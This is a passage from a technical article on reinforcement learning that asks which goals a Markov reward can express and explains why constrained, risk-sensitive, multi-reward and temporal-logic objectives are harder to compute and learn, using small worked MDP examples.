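| Property of the objective | Setting | Chance needed? | Memory needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| consistent total preorder on trajectory distributions | deadline | no | up to the whole history |
| consistent total preorder on how often state-action pairs occur | MDP with a deadline | no | a clock |
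| prefix-independent and submixing payoff | finite MDP without a deadline | no | none |
| Bouyer and colleagues' two conditions, for a given finite memory | finite MDP without a deadline | no | that memory, in every environment |
| linear or exponential utility of the undiscounted return | MDP with a deadline | no | a clock |
| exponential utility of the discounted return | finite MDP without a deadline | no | a clock |
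| exponential risk measure applied at every step, with discounting | finite MDP without a deadline | no | none |

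## Which goals can be written as a reward?

No reward can express the ranking of policies by unacceptable risk, even though that ranking has a simple optimal policy. Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, proposed in 2004 that such cases don't matter for real goals. According to his reward hypothesis, "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of a single number that the agent receives at each step.

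The computer scientist John McCarthy defined intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. Bowling and colleagues explain that, under this definition, solving reinforcement learning is enough to build artificial intelligence if Sutton is right that rewards can express every goal. In 2021, David Silver, Sutton and two colleagues made a related but stronger proposal in *Reward Is Enough*, that we can understand intelligence and all its abilities as serving the maximisation of reward.

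One of the two claims could be true and the other false. Even if some goals can't be written as rewards, an agent might still learn to plan or use language because doing so helps it earn reward. The mathematical results below are about Sutton's hypothesis, and they depend on what it means for a reward to express a goal.

### The same best policy or the same ranking

One standard is that the reward should make the right policy optimal. This is always possible if the right policy is deterministic and stationary. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, 2022) does it with a reward of +1 whenever the agent takes the action that the policy prescribes and −1 otherwise. In the lake, "climb, harvest" is not the only optimal policy under the original rewards, whatever the value of γ. It becomes the only optimal policy if the owner instead gives +1 for climbing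 in Low and for harvesting in High, and −1 for the other two actions.

This supports the hypothesis, but the designer has to know the right policy already, which leaves the agent with nothing to work out. The reward also treats all mistakes alike, so a self-driving car would lose as much for hesitating at a green light as for running a red one.

In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, Skalse and Abate argue for the stricter standard that the reward should rank all policies as the goal does. In complex environments, an algorithm rarely finds the best policy, so the reward must also correctly rank the imperfect policies it does find.

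The classical theorem for discounted rewards implies that if every optimal policy for a goal needs chance or memory, no Markov reward on the same states has the same set of optimal policies. Such a goal fails the weaker standard. The limit on the patrol boat, the two villages and the courier's delivery all fail for this reason. A reward can still make the desired policy one of many optimal ones, but a reward that is always zero does this for every policy.

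A goal that passes this test may still fail the stricter standard. In the lake with γ = 0.9, "climb, hold" maximises both the expected return and the average reward in the worst quarter of the agent's discounted time. But by the second measure, as we saw earlier, tossing a coin at the start to choose between "climb, hold" and "always harvest" is worse than following either policy. No reward can produce this ranking, because under any reward the expected return of the coin toss is halfway between those of the two policies.

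### From preferences to utilities

To find out which rankings a reward can produce, we can start from preferences instead of numbers. Suppose someone can compare probability distributions over histories, where a history is a finite sequence of steps. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern identified four conditions, or axioms, for such preferences:

- **Completeness.** For any two distributions, the person prefers one or is indifferent between them.
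- **Transitivity.** If A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- **Independence.** Mixing A and B with the same third option C, in the same proportions, never changes which of them is better.
- **Continuity.** If A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.

The first two together make the ranking a total preorder. Independence is slightly stronger than the consistency condition of Colaço Carr and colleagues, because under independence mixing also cannot turn a strict preference into a tie.

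Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh justify independence with a coin that has landed but is still covered. You get C if it shows heads, whatever you choose, and whichever of A or B you chose if it shows tails. Your choice matters only if the coin shows tails, so you should choose as if you knew it did.

The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem states that preferences satisfy these axioms if and only if they rank distributions by the expected value of some utility function u. We can construct u by giving the best outcome a utility of 1 and the worst a utility of 0. Suppose the courier's employer is indifferent between a late delivery and a 70% chance of a punctual one, with no delivery otherwise. A late delivery then has a utility of 0.7, and a 50% chance of a late delivery, with no delivery otherwise, has an expected utility of 0.35. The function is unique apart from the choice of zero and unit.

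Each axiom has critics. Bowling and colleagues cite the philosopher Ruth Chang on whether virtues such as justice and mercy can be compared at all. If they can't, completeness fails. The tie-breaking rule from the previous section satisfies every axiom except continuity. Psychologists have also shown that people often don't behave as the theory requires. Bowling and colleagues reply that how people pursue their goals is separate from what those goals are. This reply works well for careless mistakes, but less well for people who still reject an axiom after thinking about it.

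The four axioms alone give only an expected utility for whole histories. As in the section on memory, the designer can reward the agent with the change in utility at each step, which makes the hypothesis trivially true, but this reward may depend on everything that has happened. With two states and two actions, a Markov reward on state-action pairs has only four values, while there can be more than a million histories of ten steps, each with its own utility.

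### The axiom for a Markov reward

Bowling and colleagues add a fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference. Here t stands for a single step (not a time), and t·A for the distribution that begins with t and continues with A. The axiom requires that putting t in front of any two futures multiplies the difference in value between them by the same factor γ(t), which is between 0 and 1.

They state this without mentioning values, using only preferences. For all A and B, the person must be indifferent between these two lotteries:

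- t·A with probability 1/(1 + γ(t)), and B otherwise
- t·B with probability 1/(1 + γ(t)), and A otherwise

If γ(t) is 1, both probabilities are one half. The person faces two equally likely futures, one of which will be delayed by step t, and doesn't mind which is delayed, even if one is much better than the other.

The main theorem is that preferences satisfy all five axioms if and only if they rank distributions by an expected utility with u(empty history) = 0 and

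u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h)

for every step t and every history h that follows it. The reward r(t) depends only on the step itself, so it is Markov.

The proof is short. By the first four axioms, there is a utility function u, and we can set the utility of the empty history to zero. Since the person is indifferent between the two lotteries, their expected utilities are equal. After multiplying both by 1 + γ(t), we get

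u(t·A) + γ(t)u(B) = u(t·B) + γ(t)u(A)

Let A be the history h and let B be the empty history. The second term on the left disappears, and u(t·B) is the utility of the single step t, which we call r(t). This leaves the formula in the theorem. Conversely, if the formula holds, then u(t·A) − γ(t)u(A) and u(t·B) − γ(t)u(B) both equal r(t), which gives the equation above and so the fifth axiom.

Applying the formula repeatedly to a history of three steps gives

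u = r(t₁) + γ(t₁)r(t₂) + γ(t₁)γ(t₂)r(t₃)

This is an ordinary discounted return if γ(t) is the same for every step, and an undiscounted sum if it is always 1. A factor of zero ends an episode, because nothing after that step counts. The discount factor is therefore part of the goal. Bowling and colleagues give an algorithm that recovers the reward and discount functions from preferences over histories of at most two steps. For example, if taking a step once is worth 10 and taking it twice in a row is worth 19, its discount factor is 19/10 − 1 = 0.9.

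For tasks without an end, they prefer one policy to another if the first does at least as well at every task length beyond some point. This can leave two policies unranked. For example, when an agent is trying to reach a target, the steady method and the three-step cycle described earlier keep overtaking each other as the task gets longer.

**Weaker and stronger axioms.** The theorem builds on the work of Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, who use an axiom called memorylessness, which requires that if A is better than B, then t·A is better than t·B for every step t. This leads to the same formula, except that the factor on the future can be any positive number, even one above 1. They prove that if every policy has a well-defined value, some optimal policy still needs only the current state. The past adds a fixed amount and multiplies the value of the future by a positive number, so it can't change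 which future is best.

A plain sum of rewards requires a stronger axiom, additivity, which forces every factor to be 1. Suppose one route to a depot is worth 5 but damages the van, which cuts the value of everything afterwards to a tenth. Another route is worth 4 and does no damage. If the rest of the journey is worth 10, the first route gives a total of 6 and the second a total of 14. These preferences satisfy memorylessness but violate additivity.

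Their strongest axiom applies to goals where only the result matters, as in chess or freestyle swimming but not in gymnastics. The utility of a history is then φ(final state) − φ(initial state), where φ assigns a number to each state.

### How a limit breaks independence

Constrained problems don't fit this framework. In an example from Bowling and colleagues, an agent chooses L or R twice and collects two kinds of reward:

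| History | Main reward | Second reward |
|---|---|---|
| LL | 1 | −1 |
| LR | 0 | −1 |
| RL | 1 | −1 |
| RR | 0 | 1 |

The agent should maximise the expected main reward while keeping the expected second reward at zero or above. Option A is an equal chance of RL and RR, which gives an expected main reward of 0.5 and an expected second reward of 0. Option B is LL for certain, which gives a main reward of 1 and a second reward of −1. A is better because B's second reward is below zero.

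Mixing each option equally with RR turns A into (0.25, 0.5) and B into (0.5, 0). Both mixtures are within the limit, and the one with B has the higher main reward. The preference has reversed, which violates independence.

With the same numbers, the agent's preferences are also time-inconsistent. Suppose a coin toss decides whether the agent gets RR or must choose between A and B. Before the toss, the best plan is to choose B if the choice arises. Once the agent knows it must choose, B breaks the limit and A is better. Bowling and colleagues think one may reject independence, but that it is much harder to defend a goal that depends on what might have happened but didn't.

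There is a good reply to the objection from time inconsistency when the limit covers many agents. If a company runs a thousand vehicles and limits their average emissions, about half of the coin tosses actually lead to RR, and those vehicles offset the others, so B is still the right choice after an unlucky toss. A supporter of the hypothesis could answer that the goal belongs to the whole fleet, which should therefore be treated as a single agent with a single history. The objection is stronger for one vehicle on one journey.

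### When the right action in one state depends on another

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) described a task as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of trajectories. They found tasks of each kind that no Markov reward can express.

Their main example has two states and two actions, and the acceptable policies are those that act differently in the two states. To see why no reward works, imagine an agent that walks back and forth between two rooms and presses a red or a blue button in each. The owner wants it to use a different colour in each room. Under a Markov reward, a deterministic stationary policy's value is the sum of a contribution from the first room and one from the second, each of which depends only on the button pressed there. Therefore

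value(red, blue) + value(blue, red) = value(red, red) + value(blue, blue)

If both acceptable policies were better than both unacceptable ones, the left side would be larger than the right.

This goal violates the fifth axiom. Blue is better than red after red but worse than red after blue, and no factor γ(t) between 0 and 1 can reverse a preference. Abel and colleagues give a more natural example of the same kind, in which an agent on a grid may choose any direction but should then keep moving in it.

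Some tasks can be expressed as a reward only if the acceptable policies don't have to be equally good. Suppose the owner accepts every policy except pressing blue in both rooms. No reward makes the three acceptable policies equally good and better than the fourth, because by the equation above the fourth would then be just as good. But a reward of 1 for each red press makes all three better than the fourth, although not equally good.

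When every policy visits every state, a reward can make a set of deterministic policies the optimal ones if and only if the set consists of all combinations of permitted actions, given a list of permitted actions for each state. The optimal policies always have this form because the best actions in one state don't depend on the choices made in another. Any set of this form can be made optimal by giving permitted actions a reward of 0 and all others −1. For example, a reward can express "red or blue in the first room, only red in the second", but not "different colours in the two rooms", because the colours permitted in one room would then depend on the choice made in the other.

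This makes expressible sets rare. With four states and three actions, there are 81 deterministic stationary policies. A reward can make exactly two of them optimal only if they differ in a single state. Two different policies picked at random have an 8 in 80, or 10%, chance of meeting this condition.

**A test for expressibility.** Abel and colleagues give an algorithm that decides whether a suitable reward exists and, if so, finds it. For a set of acceptable policies, it works as follows:

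1. Calculate the occupancy measure of each acceptable policy, and of every unacceptable policy that differs from an acceptable one in exactly one state.
2. Treat the rewards as unknowns. The value of each policy is then a linear function of them.
3. Require the acceptable policies to have equal values and to beat these neighbours by a margin, and use linear programming to make the margin as large as possible.
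4. If the margin is positive, return the reward. Otherwise, no suitable reward exists.

The algorithm can ignore more distant policies because, as in policy iteration, any policy that isn't optimal can be improved one state at a time until it is. The sequence of improvements from an unacceptable policy to an optimal one includes a neighbour of the acceptable set, so the original policy was no better than that neighbour.

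The computing time is polynomial in the size of the input, but the input includes the list of policies, which can be enormous. The problem becomes NP-hard if the reward can take only a few fixed values, such as 0 and 1.

Abel and colleagues then tested random sets of policies, with 200 sets for each data point. The standard environment had four states, three actions and γ = 0.95. They varied six features, including the number of states, the discount factor and the number of acceptable policies. In nearly every setting, no reward could express some of the sets, so the problem isn't limited to contrived examples. The fraction that a reward could express fell as the acceptable policies became more different, as we would expect, because two policies that differ in many states can be combined into many other policies. The researchers warn that the trends may not hold in other environments. Random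 sets of policies also may not resemble the tasks people set.

They also tested a reward that their algorithm had designed. A Q-learning agent had to cross a small grid with a goal and a fire, slipping sideways on 35% of its moves. The two acceptable policies were very cautious near the fire. Over 50 runs, the agent quickly learned one of them from the designed reward. With the usual reward of +1 for the goal and −1 for the fire, it learned slightly different behaviour, because that reward doesn't require as much caution.

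**One reward for several environments.** A reward may also work in one environment but not in another. In an example from Abel and colleagues, the agent should take action 1 in state X and action 2 in state Y. In the first environment, action 1 means "stay" and action 2 means "switch", so the agent should end up in X. In the second, the meanings are swapped, so it should end up in Y. A reward that depends only on the state can't favour both outcomes, but one that also depends on the action can, by giving +1 for the prescribed actions. This example is therefore weaker than the one with two rooms.

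### What a richer state can repair

Adding the colour of the last press to the state solves the two-room problem. A reward of 1 for each change of colour is then Markov. Both acceptable policies earn it at every step after the first, and the other two never do. Bowling and colleagues cite later work by Abel and others that resolves the example in a similar way.

They also extend their theorem to a designer who sees more than the agent does. For example, the designer might keep a record of the courier's stops and give the reward on delivery. The five axioms then apply to the designer's preferences over these records. But if the courier can't see the record, part of the state is hidden from it, and it may need its own memory to act well.

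This reply makes the hypothesis difficult to refute, because if the state may contain the whole history, every goal that satisfies the first four axioms can be written as a reward. But a richer state can't repair a failure of independence or continuity. In the example with two villages, tossing a coin at the start to choose between two policies is better than following either one. However much memory we add to the state, the expected return of the toss is still the average of the two policies' expected returns, so it can't exceed both.

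Bowling and colleagues attribute the problem in the earlier variance-penalty example to the fifth axiom, and suggest adding memory to the state. Adding memory recovers the best policy, but not the ranking. With a penalty of four times the variance, always earning 0 scores 0 and always earning 10 scores 10, while a fair coin toss between the two scores 5 − 100 = −95. A mixture that is worse than both of its parts violates independence, so no reward on any state can reproduce this ranking.

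### Several rewards, risk and what the agent could do

Abel and colleagues show that some tasks cannot be expressed as a Markovian reward. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* examines which goals in three common classes cannot be expressed this way, using the stricter standard that the reward must rank all policies correctly.

**Several rewards.** Suppose a goal ranks policies by their expected returns on several rewards. Skalse and Abate prove that a single Markov reward with the same states and discount factor can express the goal only if the goal is equivalent to a weighted sum of those returns. This is because every expected return is linear in the occupancy measure, so a single return that depends only on the others must be a linear function of them.

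Skalse and Abate's result excludes maximising the smallest return, meeting as many targets as possible, respecting a limit, and putting one reward strictly before another, except in special cases where only one reward matters. They compare it to a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi, who showed in 1955 that, under certain conditions, a group's utility must be a weighted sum of its members' utilities.

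In a 2022 reply to *Reward Is Enough*, Vamplew and colleagues argued that agents with several rewards can capture important aspects of intelligence that agents with one reward can't. According to Skalse and Abate, the reply relies on qualitative arguments and evidence from biology. The theorem on weighted sums supports part of the argument, since several rewards can express more goals than one, but it doesn't address whether an agent needs several rewards to become intelligent.

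**Risk.** Caution can be expressed as a concave utility f(G) of the original return G. Skalse and Abate prove that if γ is at least 0.5 and two rewards rank all conceivable trajectories in the same way, then one return is a rescaled and shifted version of the other. So no second Markov reward can have a return equal to the exponential, logarithmic, power or quadratic utilities of G that economists use.

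The condition on γ may not be necessary, but a small example shows that some lower limit is. Suppose an agent chooses one of three actions at every step, with γ = 0.1. One reward function assigns the actions 0, 1 and 2, and another assigns them 0, 1 and 1.9. A difference in reward at one step always outweighs all later differences combined, so both returns rank trajectories identically, by the first step at which the actions differ, just as a dictionary orders words. Yet neither return is a rescaled version of the other.

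The theorem also covers every possible sequence of states and actions. In an environment shaped like a tree, only one path leads to each final state, so the state records the history. The designer can then make the final reward any function of the return. But this requires detailed knowledge of the environment, and the reward may not work in a different one.

Exponential utility can be expressed in another way, if we allow the discount factor to vary as Bowling and colleagues do. Suppose rewards are never negative, there is no discounting, and the agent maximises the expected value of 1 − exp(−G). For a first reward r followed by a further return G,

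1 − exp(−(r + G)) = (1 − exp(−r)) + exp(−r) × (1 − exp(−G))

This has the form r(t) + γ(t)u(h), with a new reward of 1 − exp(−r) and a discount factor of exp(−r). In the lake, holding gives a reward of 2, which becomes a new reward of 0.86 and a discount factor of 0.14. A larger reward now therefore reduces the weight on later rewards. This does not contradict Skalse and Abate's result, which assumes the same constant discount factor for both returns.

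Skalse and Abate's third class, modal tasks, concerns what the agent could do. An example is "you should always be able to return to the start", which doesn't require the agent to return. A designer might want this when training a robot in a simulation that may differ from the real world, since keeping a way back leaves room for error.

An ordinary reward can express such a task in any one environment. If some doors in a building lock behind the robot, the designer can list the rooms with no way back and penalise the robot for entering them. But if someone changes the locks, the list is wrong. Skalse and Abate prove that no single Markov reward expresses a modal task in every environment, unless the task doesn't really depend on what is possible. They object that the designer must know the environment to make the list, when reinforcement learning is supposed to work without that knowledge.

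Modal tasks also don't fit the framework of Bowling and colleagues, who define a goal as a preference over histories without reference to the environment. In a modal task, the same walk through the building can be acceptable or unacceptable depending on the locks.

### Comparing other ways to state a goal

If a Markov reward can't express a goal, the designer can look for something else that does. Subramani and colleagues compare 17 ways to state goals. They count one as at least as expressive as another if, in every environment, it can produce every ranking of policies that the other can.

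None of the practical options is clearly best. Reward machines, linear temporal logic, long-run average reward, rewards with a penalty or bonus on the policy's action probabilities, and nonlinear functions of the return can each express a task that the others can't. The most expressive options are very general, such as an arbitrary ranking of all policies, but Subramani and colleagues suspect that no algorithm can optimise these efficiently in general. They advise designers to learn several methods and choose one to suit the task.

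Their comparison covers only stationary policies, which may be randomised. They chose these to stay close to common algorithms such as Q-learning, which search only for stationary policies. A goal therefore counts as expressible if the method ranks the stationary policies correctly, even when the best policy needs memory. For the courier, this excludes policies that remember whether the parcel is on board.

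Considering only stationary policies can also hide differences between methods of specifying goals. A stationary policy's occupancy measure determines its action probabilities in every state it visits, and therefore its distribution over trajectories. Among stationary policies, a ranking based on occupancy measures can therefore express anything that a ranking based on whole trajectories can. This is not true when policies can have memory. In the lake example, a single coin toss at the start and a fresh draw at every step gave the same occupancy measure, but only the second ensured that the agent eventually left Low.

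## What becomes harder to compute and learn without a reward?

Subramani and colleagues suspect, but have not proved, that no algorithm can efficiently optimise the most general objectives. Researchers have proved that several narrower kinds of objective cause difficulties. Depending on the objective, we may lose the ability to improve a policy one state at a time, compute the best policy quickly, or learn a good policy with any guarantee.

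### Improving a policy one state at a time

Policy iteration works because the agent can combine improvements in different states without doing harm. This is no longer true for general objectives. Suppose the owner of the lake is gathering data and wants the agent to use all four actions about equally often. One way to score this is

F(d) = 1 − Σ d(s, a)²

where d is the occupancy measure. F is 0 for an agent that does the same thing at every step, and it would be 0.75 for an agent that spent exactly a quarter of its time on each action. It is concave, so it tends to favour mixtures.

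With γ = 0.9 and a start in Low, four policies have these scores:

| In Low | Harvest in High | Hold in High |
|---|---|---|
| climb 10% of the time | 0.30 | 0.55 |
| always climb | 0.50 | 0.18 |

An agent that rarely climbs from Low and always harvests in High scores 0.30. It could raise its score by holding in High or by always climbing from Low, if it made either change alone. Making both lowers the score to 0.18, because the agent then spends 90% of its time holding. The better action in High therefore depends on what the agent does in Low.

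The better action in High also depends on where the agent starts. If the agent climbs from Low 10% of the time but starts in High, harvesting in High scores 0.41 and holding scores 0, because an agent that holds never leaves High. Holding was better when the agent started in Low.

A table with one value per state and action can't capture this. Milosevic and Scherf point out that Q-learning fails on such objectives unless adapted, because the Bellman optimality equation no longer describes the best policy.

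Limits on resources cause the same trouble. *Resource Allocation Among Agents with MDP-Induced Preferences* (2011) analyses a problem in which one can't choose the best actions for different states independently, because the state doesn't record the resources. Adding the resources to the state makes the usual equations apply again, but the number of states then grows exponentially with the number of resources. Some stationary deterministic policy is still optimal for this problem, but finding it is NP-hard.

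### Computing the best policy

For a reward objective in a known finite MDP, algorithms can find an optimal policy in polynomial time, meaning that the computing time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. NP-hard problems probably have no polynomial-time algorithm.

**Mean and variance.** In *Mean-Variance Optimization in Markov Decision Processes*, Mannor and Tsitsiklis study finite MDPs with a deadline and rational rewards and probabilities. They prove that it is NP-hard to decide whether some policy's total reward has a mean of at least λ and a variance of at most v, for given numbers λ and v. This holds whether policies may use the whole history or only the state, the time and the total reward so far, and whether or not they may use chance.

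Their proof starts from the problem of splitting a set of numbers, such as 2, 3, 4 and 5, into two groups with equal sums. With probability 1/2, the process ends at once with a total of 0. Otherwise, the agent passes through four states, one for each number, and chooses whether to gain or lose that number. The variance is zero only if this second branch also ends at 0, so the agent has to find a split such as +2 − 3 − 4 + 5. That is easy with four numbers, but a hundred numbers allow 2¹⁰⁰ combinations. To maximise expected reward in the same MDP, the agent only has to gain every number.

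The puzzle is hard only when the numbers have many digits. If the rewards are whole numbers between −K and K, the total after T steps has at most 2KT + 1 possible values. One can then add the running total to the state and use linear programming to check whether some policy has a mean of exactly λ and a variance of at most v. This takes time polynomial in K, not in the number of digits of K, so it is practical for rewards up to 100 but not for rewards with 50 digits.

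Policies that depend only on the current state and time are harder to optimise. The problem is NP-hard even if every reward is −1, 0 or 1. The agent may reach the same state with different reward totals, and its behaviour there has to suit all of them. This constraint is enough to encode a difficult logic puzzle. In this case, memory both improves the best achievable result and makes the computation easier.

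Mannor and Tsitsiklis gave an approximation algorithm for the general problem that allows a small error in both the mean and the variance. Its running time is again polynomial in K. They left open whether an exact algorithm could also run in time polynomial in K. Fourteen years later, *Mean-Variance Optimization and Algorithm for Finite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes* (2025) still said the field had no efficient approach to the problem.

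**Deterministic policies under a limit.** When an expected cost is limited, the best randomised policy is easy to compute by linear programming, but the best deterministic policy is not. For example, an agent loading a van might meet three parcels in turn and have to keep the expected load to at most 10 kg.

| Parcel | Weight | Value | Value per kg |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 kg | 10 | 1.67 |
| B | 5 kg | 8 | 1.6 |
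| C | 5 kg | 7 | 1.4 |

An agent that can use chance considers the parcels in order of value per kilogram. It takes A for certain and B with probability 0.8, which gives an expected load of 10 kg and an expected value of 16.4. A deterministic agent can't take both A and B. Its best choice is B and C, worth 15, which leaves out A, the parcel with the highest value per kilogram. The deterministic agent's task is the knapsack problem, a standard NP-hard problem.

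McMahan's *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (2024) notes that such problems were first proved NP-hard nearly 25 years earlier. It gives an algorithm that finds a deterministic policy within a chosen error of the best one, in time polynomial in the size of the problem and in the inverse of the error. Ordinary backward induction fails here because the cost the agent may incur in one branch depends on the cost it incurs in the others, so McMahan instead minimises the cost of achieving a required value.

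He adds to the state the value the agent still has to deliver. At each step, the agent chooses an action and sets a new requirement for each possible next state. For example, if it has to deliver 10, receives 2 now and faces two equally likely next states, it can require 8 in each, or 16 in one and 0 in the other. Rounding the requirements keeps the number of possible values manageable.

The algorithm also handles a limit that no trajectory may exceed, but not several limits at once or a limit on the *probability* of exceeding a budget. McMahan cites proofs that even approximate solutions are computationally intractable in both cases.

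Chance makes the van problem easier to solve, but it doesn't always help. *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2023) studies a budget that the agent may not exceed at any moment. For every randomised policy that respects such a budget, some deterministic policy does at least as well, so the agent never needs chance. The problem is NP-complete all the same, even with one state, two actions and no randomness in the environment. (An NP-complete problem is an NP-hard one whose solutions are quick to check.)

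Putting one goal strictly before another can also make the search for a policy hard. In *On Minimizing Total Discounted Cost in MDPs Subject to Reachability Constraints* (2021), the agent must first maximise its probability of reaching a target and then keep its discounted cost low. Deciding whether a stationary deterministic policy can bring the cost below a given level is NP-complete.

### Learning from experience

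So far we have assumed that the transition probabilities are known. An agent that has to learn them isn't guaranteed to find the exact optimum, so researchers ask for a policy that is "probably approximately correct", meaning that with probability at least 1 − δ its value is within ε of the best. The number of steps needed to learn it may depend on δ, ε and the number of states and actions, but not on the unknown probabilities. Algorithms with this guarantee exist for discounted rewards.

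Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021) prove in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* that no such algorithm exists for most goals in linear temporal logic. Suppose an agent stands in a corridor with two buttons, and its goal is to reach a garden eventually. One button opens the door to the garden with probability p each time the agent presses it. The other opens a trapdoor, also with probability p, and the agent can't get out. Otherwise nothing happens. The agent doesn't know which button is which.

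If the agent knew, it would keep pressing the right button and reach the garden with probability 1, however small p is. Pressing the wrong one for ever gives a probability of 0. But the agent learns nothing until one of the doors opens during training, and with probability (1 − p)ᴺ neither opens in N presses. It then has to guess, and in one of the two possible worlds it guesses wrong at least half the time. To keep the chance of failure below δ in both, it needs

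(1 − p)ᴺ / 2 ≤ δ, or N ≥ log(2δ) / log(1 − p)

For δ = 0.1, this means about 1,600 presses if p is 0.001 and 1.6 million if p is one in a million. No fixed number of presses is enough for every value of p. Letting the agent restart, or even test any state and action at will, doesn't change this.

Yang and colleagues extend the argument to every temporal-logic goal for which no fixed number of steps is always enough to tell whether the goal has been met. "Never enter the trap" is such a goal, because a trajectory that has avoided the trap so far may still enter it later. The result does not apply when a fixed number of steps is always enough, as with "reach the garden within 100 steps". The courier's delivery from A to B is therefore learnable with a deadline but not without one.

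Both reward objectives and other goals can have this weakness. Long-run average reward has it because a very rare transition can determine where the agent stays forever. Discounted reward and goals with a deadline avoid it because they give little or no weight to the distant future.

Yang and colleagues tested existing algorithms in an environment like the corridor, with p between 0.1 and 0.001 and up to 100,000 samples. They counted a run as successful if the learned policy was within 0.1 of the best. The number of samples the algorithms needed to succeed 90% of the time rose steeply as p fell.

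**Ways around the result.** An agent given a lower bound on the transition probabilities can calculate how long to train. For example, if the probability p that a press opens the door is at least 0.01, 459 presses are enough to open it with 99% probability. Another option is an algorithm that reports a guaranteed bound on how far its policy is from optimal, although the bound may be too loose to be informative.

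A third option is to discount the goal. If the agent receives 1 on reaching the garden and γ is 0.9, always pressing the right button is worth

p / (1 − 0.9(1 − p))

which is less than 10p. With p = 0.001, it is worth about 0.01, so even the wrong button is within 0.01 of the best. Either p is large enough for the agent to discover which button is which, or the choice hardly matters. Yang and colleagues conjecture that discounted and similarly relaxed versions of temporal logic are learnable for this reason, but they don't prove it.

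The relaxed goal can rank routes differently from the original goal, though. Suppose one route reaches the garden for certain after 20 steps, and another reaches it at once with probability 1/2 and otherwise never. With γ = 0.9, the certain route is worth 0.9²⁰, or about 0.12, and the gamble is worth 0.5. The agent prefers the certain route only if γ is above about 0.966, and in an unknown environment nobody can say in advance how high γ needs to be. The method of Hahn and colleagues has a similar limitation. It replaces an omega-regular goal with the goal of reaching a target state, and its values approach the true probabilities of success only as a parameter approaches 1.

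### Solving a series of reward problems

If the objective is a concave function of the occupancy measure, the agent can still use reward-based algorithms, as long as it uses them repeatedly. The slope of F at the current occupancy measure tells us how much a little more time on each state-action pair would raise the score. We can treat these slopes as rewards:

1. Calculate the occupancy measure d of the current policy.
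2. Give each state-action pair a reward equal to the slope of F there. For the owner's objective, this is −2d(s, a), so the agent pays more for actions it already uses a lot.
3. Find a policy that maximises this reward.
4. Mix the new policy with the old ones, and repeat.

Suppose the agent begins with "climb, hold", which scores 0.18.

| | Low: harvest | Low: climb | High: hold | High: harvest | Score |
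|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting occupancy | 0 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.18 |
| First reward | 0 | −0.2 | −1.8 | 0 | |
| Occupancy after mixing in "always harvest" | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0 | 0.545 |
| Second reward | −1 | −0.1 | −0.9 | 0 | |
| Occupancy after mixing in "climb, harvest" | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.73 |

Under the first reward, holding carries a large penalty. The average reward over discounted time is −1.64 for "climb, hold", −0.11 for "climb, harvest" and 0 for "always harvest", so "always harvest" is the best policy. The agent now picks one of its two policies at the start, each with probability 1/2, and keeps to it.

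In the second round, harvesting in Low now brings a large penalty too. "Always harvest" earns −1, "climb, hold" earns −0.82 and "climb, harvest" earns about −0.05. The agent adds this third policy and follows each of the three with probability 1/3. Its score of 0.73 is already close to the best possible score of just under 0.75.

F is concave, so its tangent line at the current point never lies below it. The most any policy could gain over the current mixture under the slope reward is therefore an upper limit on how far that mixture is from the best. After the second round, this limit is 0.17 and the true gap is 0.02. The agent can calculate the limit without knowing the optimum, so it can stop when the limit is small enough.

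The guarantee applies to the mixture, not to the last policy. On their own, the three policies score 0.18, 0 and 0.50. At the best mixture, the slope reward makes every policy in the lake equally good, so an algorithm that maximised this reward alone could return any of them. In a small MDP, we can convert the mixture into a single stationary policy by dividing d(s, a) by d(s), as we did with the patrol boat. After two rounds, this policy climbs from Low with probability 0.39 and holds in High with probability 0.66. In a large MDP, calculating the shares d(s, a) and d(s) can be as hard as the original problem.

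### A game between a policy and a reward

We can also describe the same procedure as a game. The owner's objective is equal to

F(d) = min over c of [ 1 + Σ c(s, a)² − 2 Σ c(s, a) d(s, a) ]

because the minimum occurs where c equals d. One player chooses a policy to make the expression in brackets large, while the other chooses the numbers c to make it small. For any fixed c, the policy player faces an ordinary reward problem with a reward of −2c(s, a). The reward player does best to predict how the policy player will spend its time and charge for it. As in rock-paper-scissors, the policy player does best to mix.

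Milosevic and Scherf trace this view through earlier work on concave objectives. The policy player faces an MDP whose rewards keep changing, and algorithms for such problems already exist.

The game also gives a way to handle a limit. A fixed penalty for using the patrol boat can't by itself keep the agent at the 45% limit. But the other player can raise the penalty whenever average use so far is above 45% and lower it whenever average use is below. The agent then switches between always holding and never holding, and if the adjustments are small enough, its average use settles near the limit. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows that a constrained problem is equivalent to a game in which an opponent chooses the penalties, provided that at least one policy stays strictly within every limit.

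### Policy gradients for general objectives

Mixing whole policies is awkward when each policy is a large neural network. An alternative is to adjust a single randomised policy in small steps. The slope of the objective with respect to an action's probability is

∂F / ∂π(a | s) = d(s) × Q(s, a)

where Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a in s and then following the current policy, with the slopes of F as rewards. This is the same formula as for an ordinary reward, except that the reward changes whenever the policy does. In the lake, such a method can approach the best stationary policy directly. That policy climbs from Low with probability 0.52 and holds in High with probability 0.53.

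Milosevic and Scherf argue that many popular algorithms need little change to work in this way. Methods such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO) already take small steps based on a straight-line approximation, so it makes little difference whether the objective is straight or curved. With neural networks, these methods can't guarantee more than a local optimum for either kind of objective. This is a good reason to try them, but it doesn't show that curved objectives are as easy in practice as straight ones, since a curved objective also requires the agent to estimate how it spends its time.

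Their own small test used a grid of 25 squares, where two policies had to behave as differently as possible while their combined behaviour stayed close to that of a given policy. A version of policy gradient that measures the size of each policy update by the change in occupancy came close to the best solution. They leave proofs of convergence to future work.

### Recent algorithms and their guarantees

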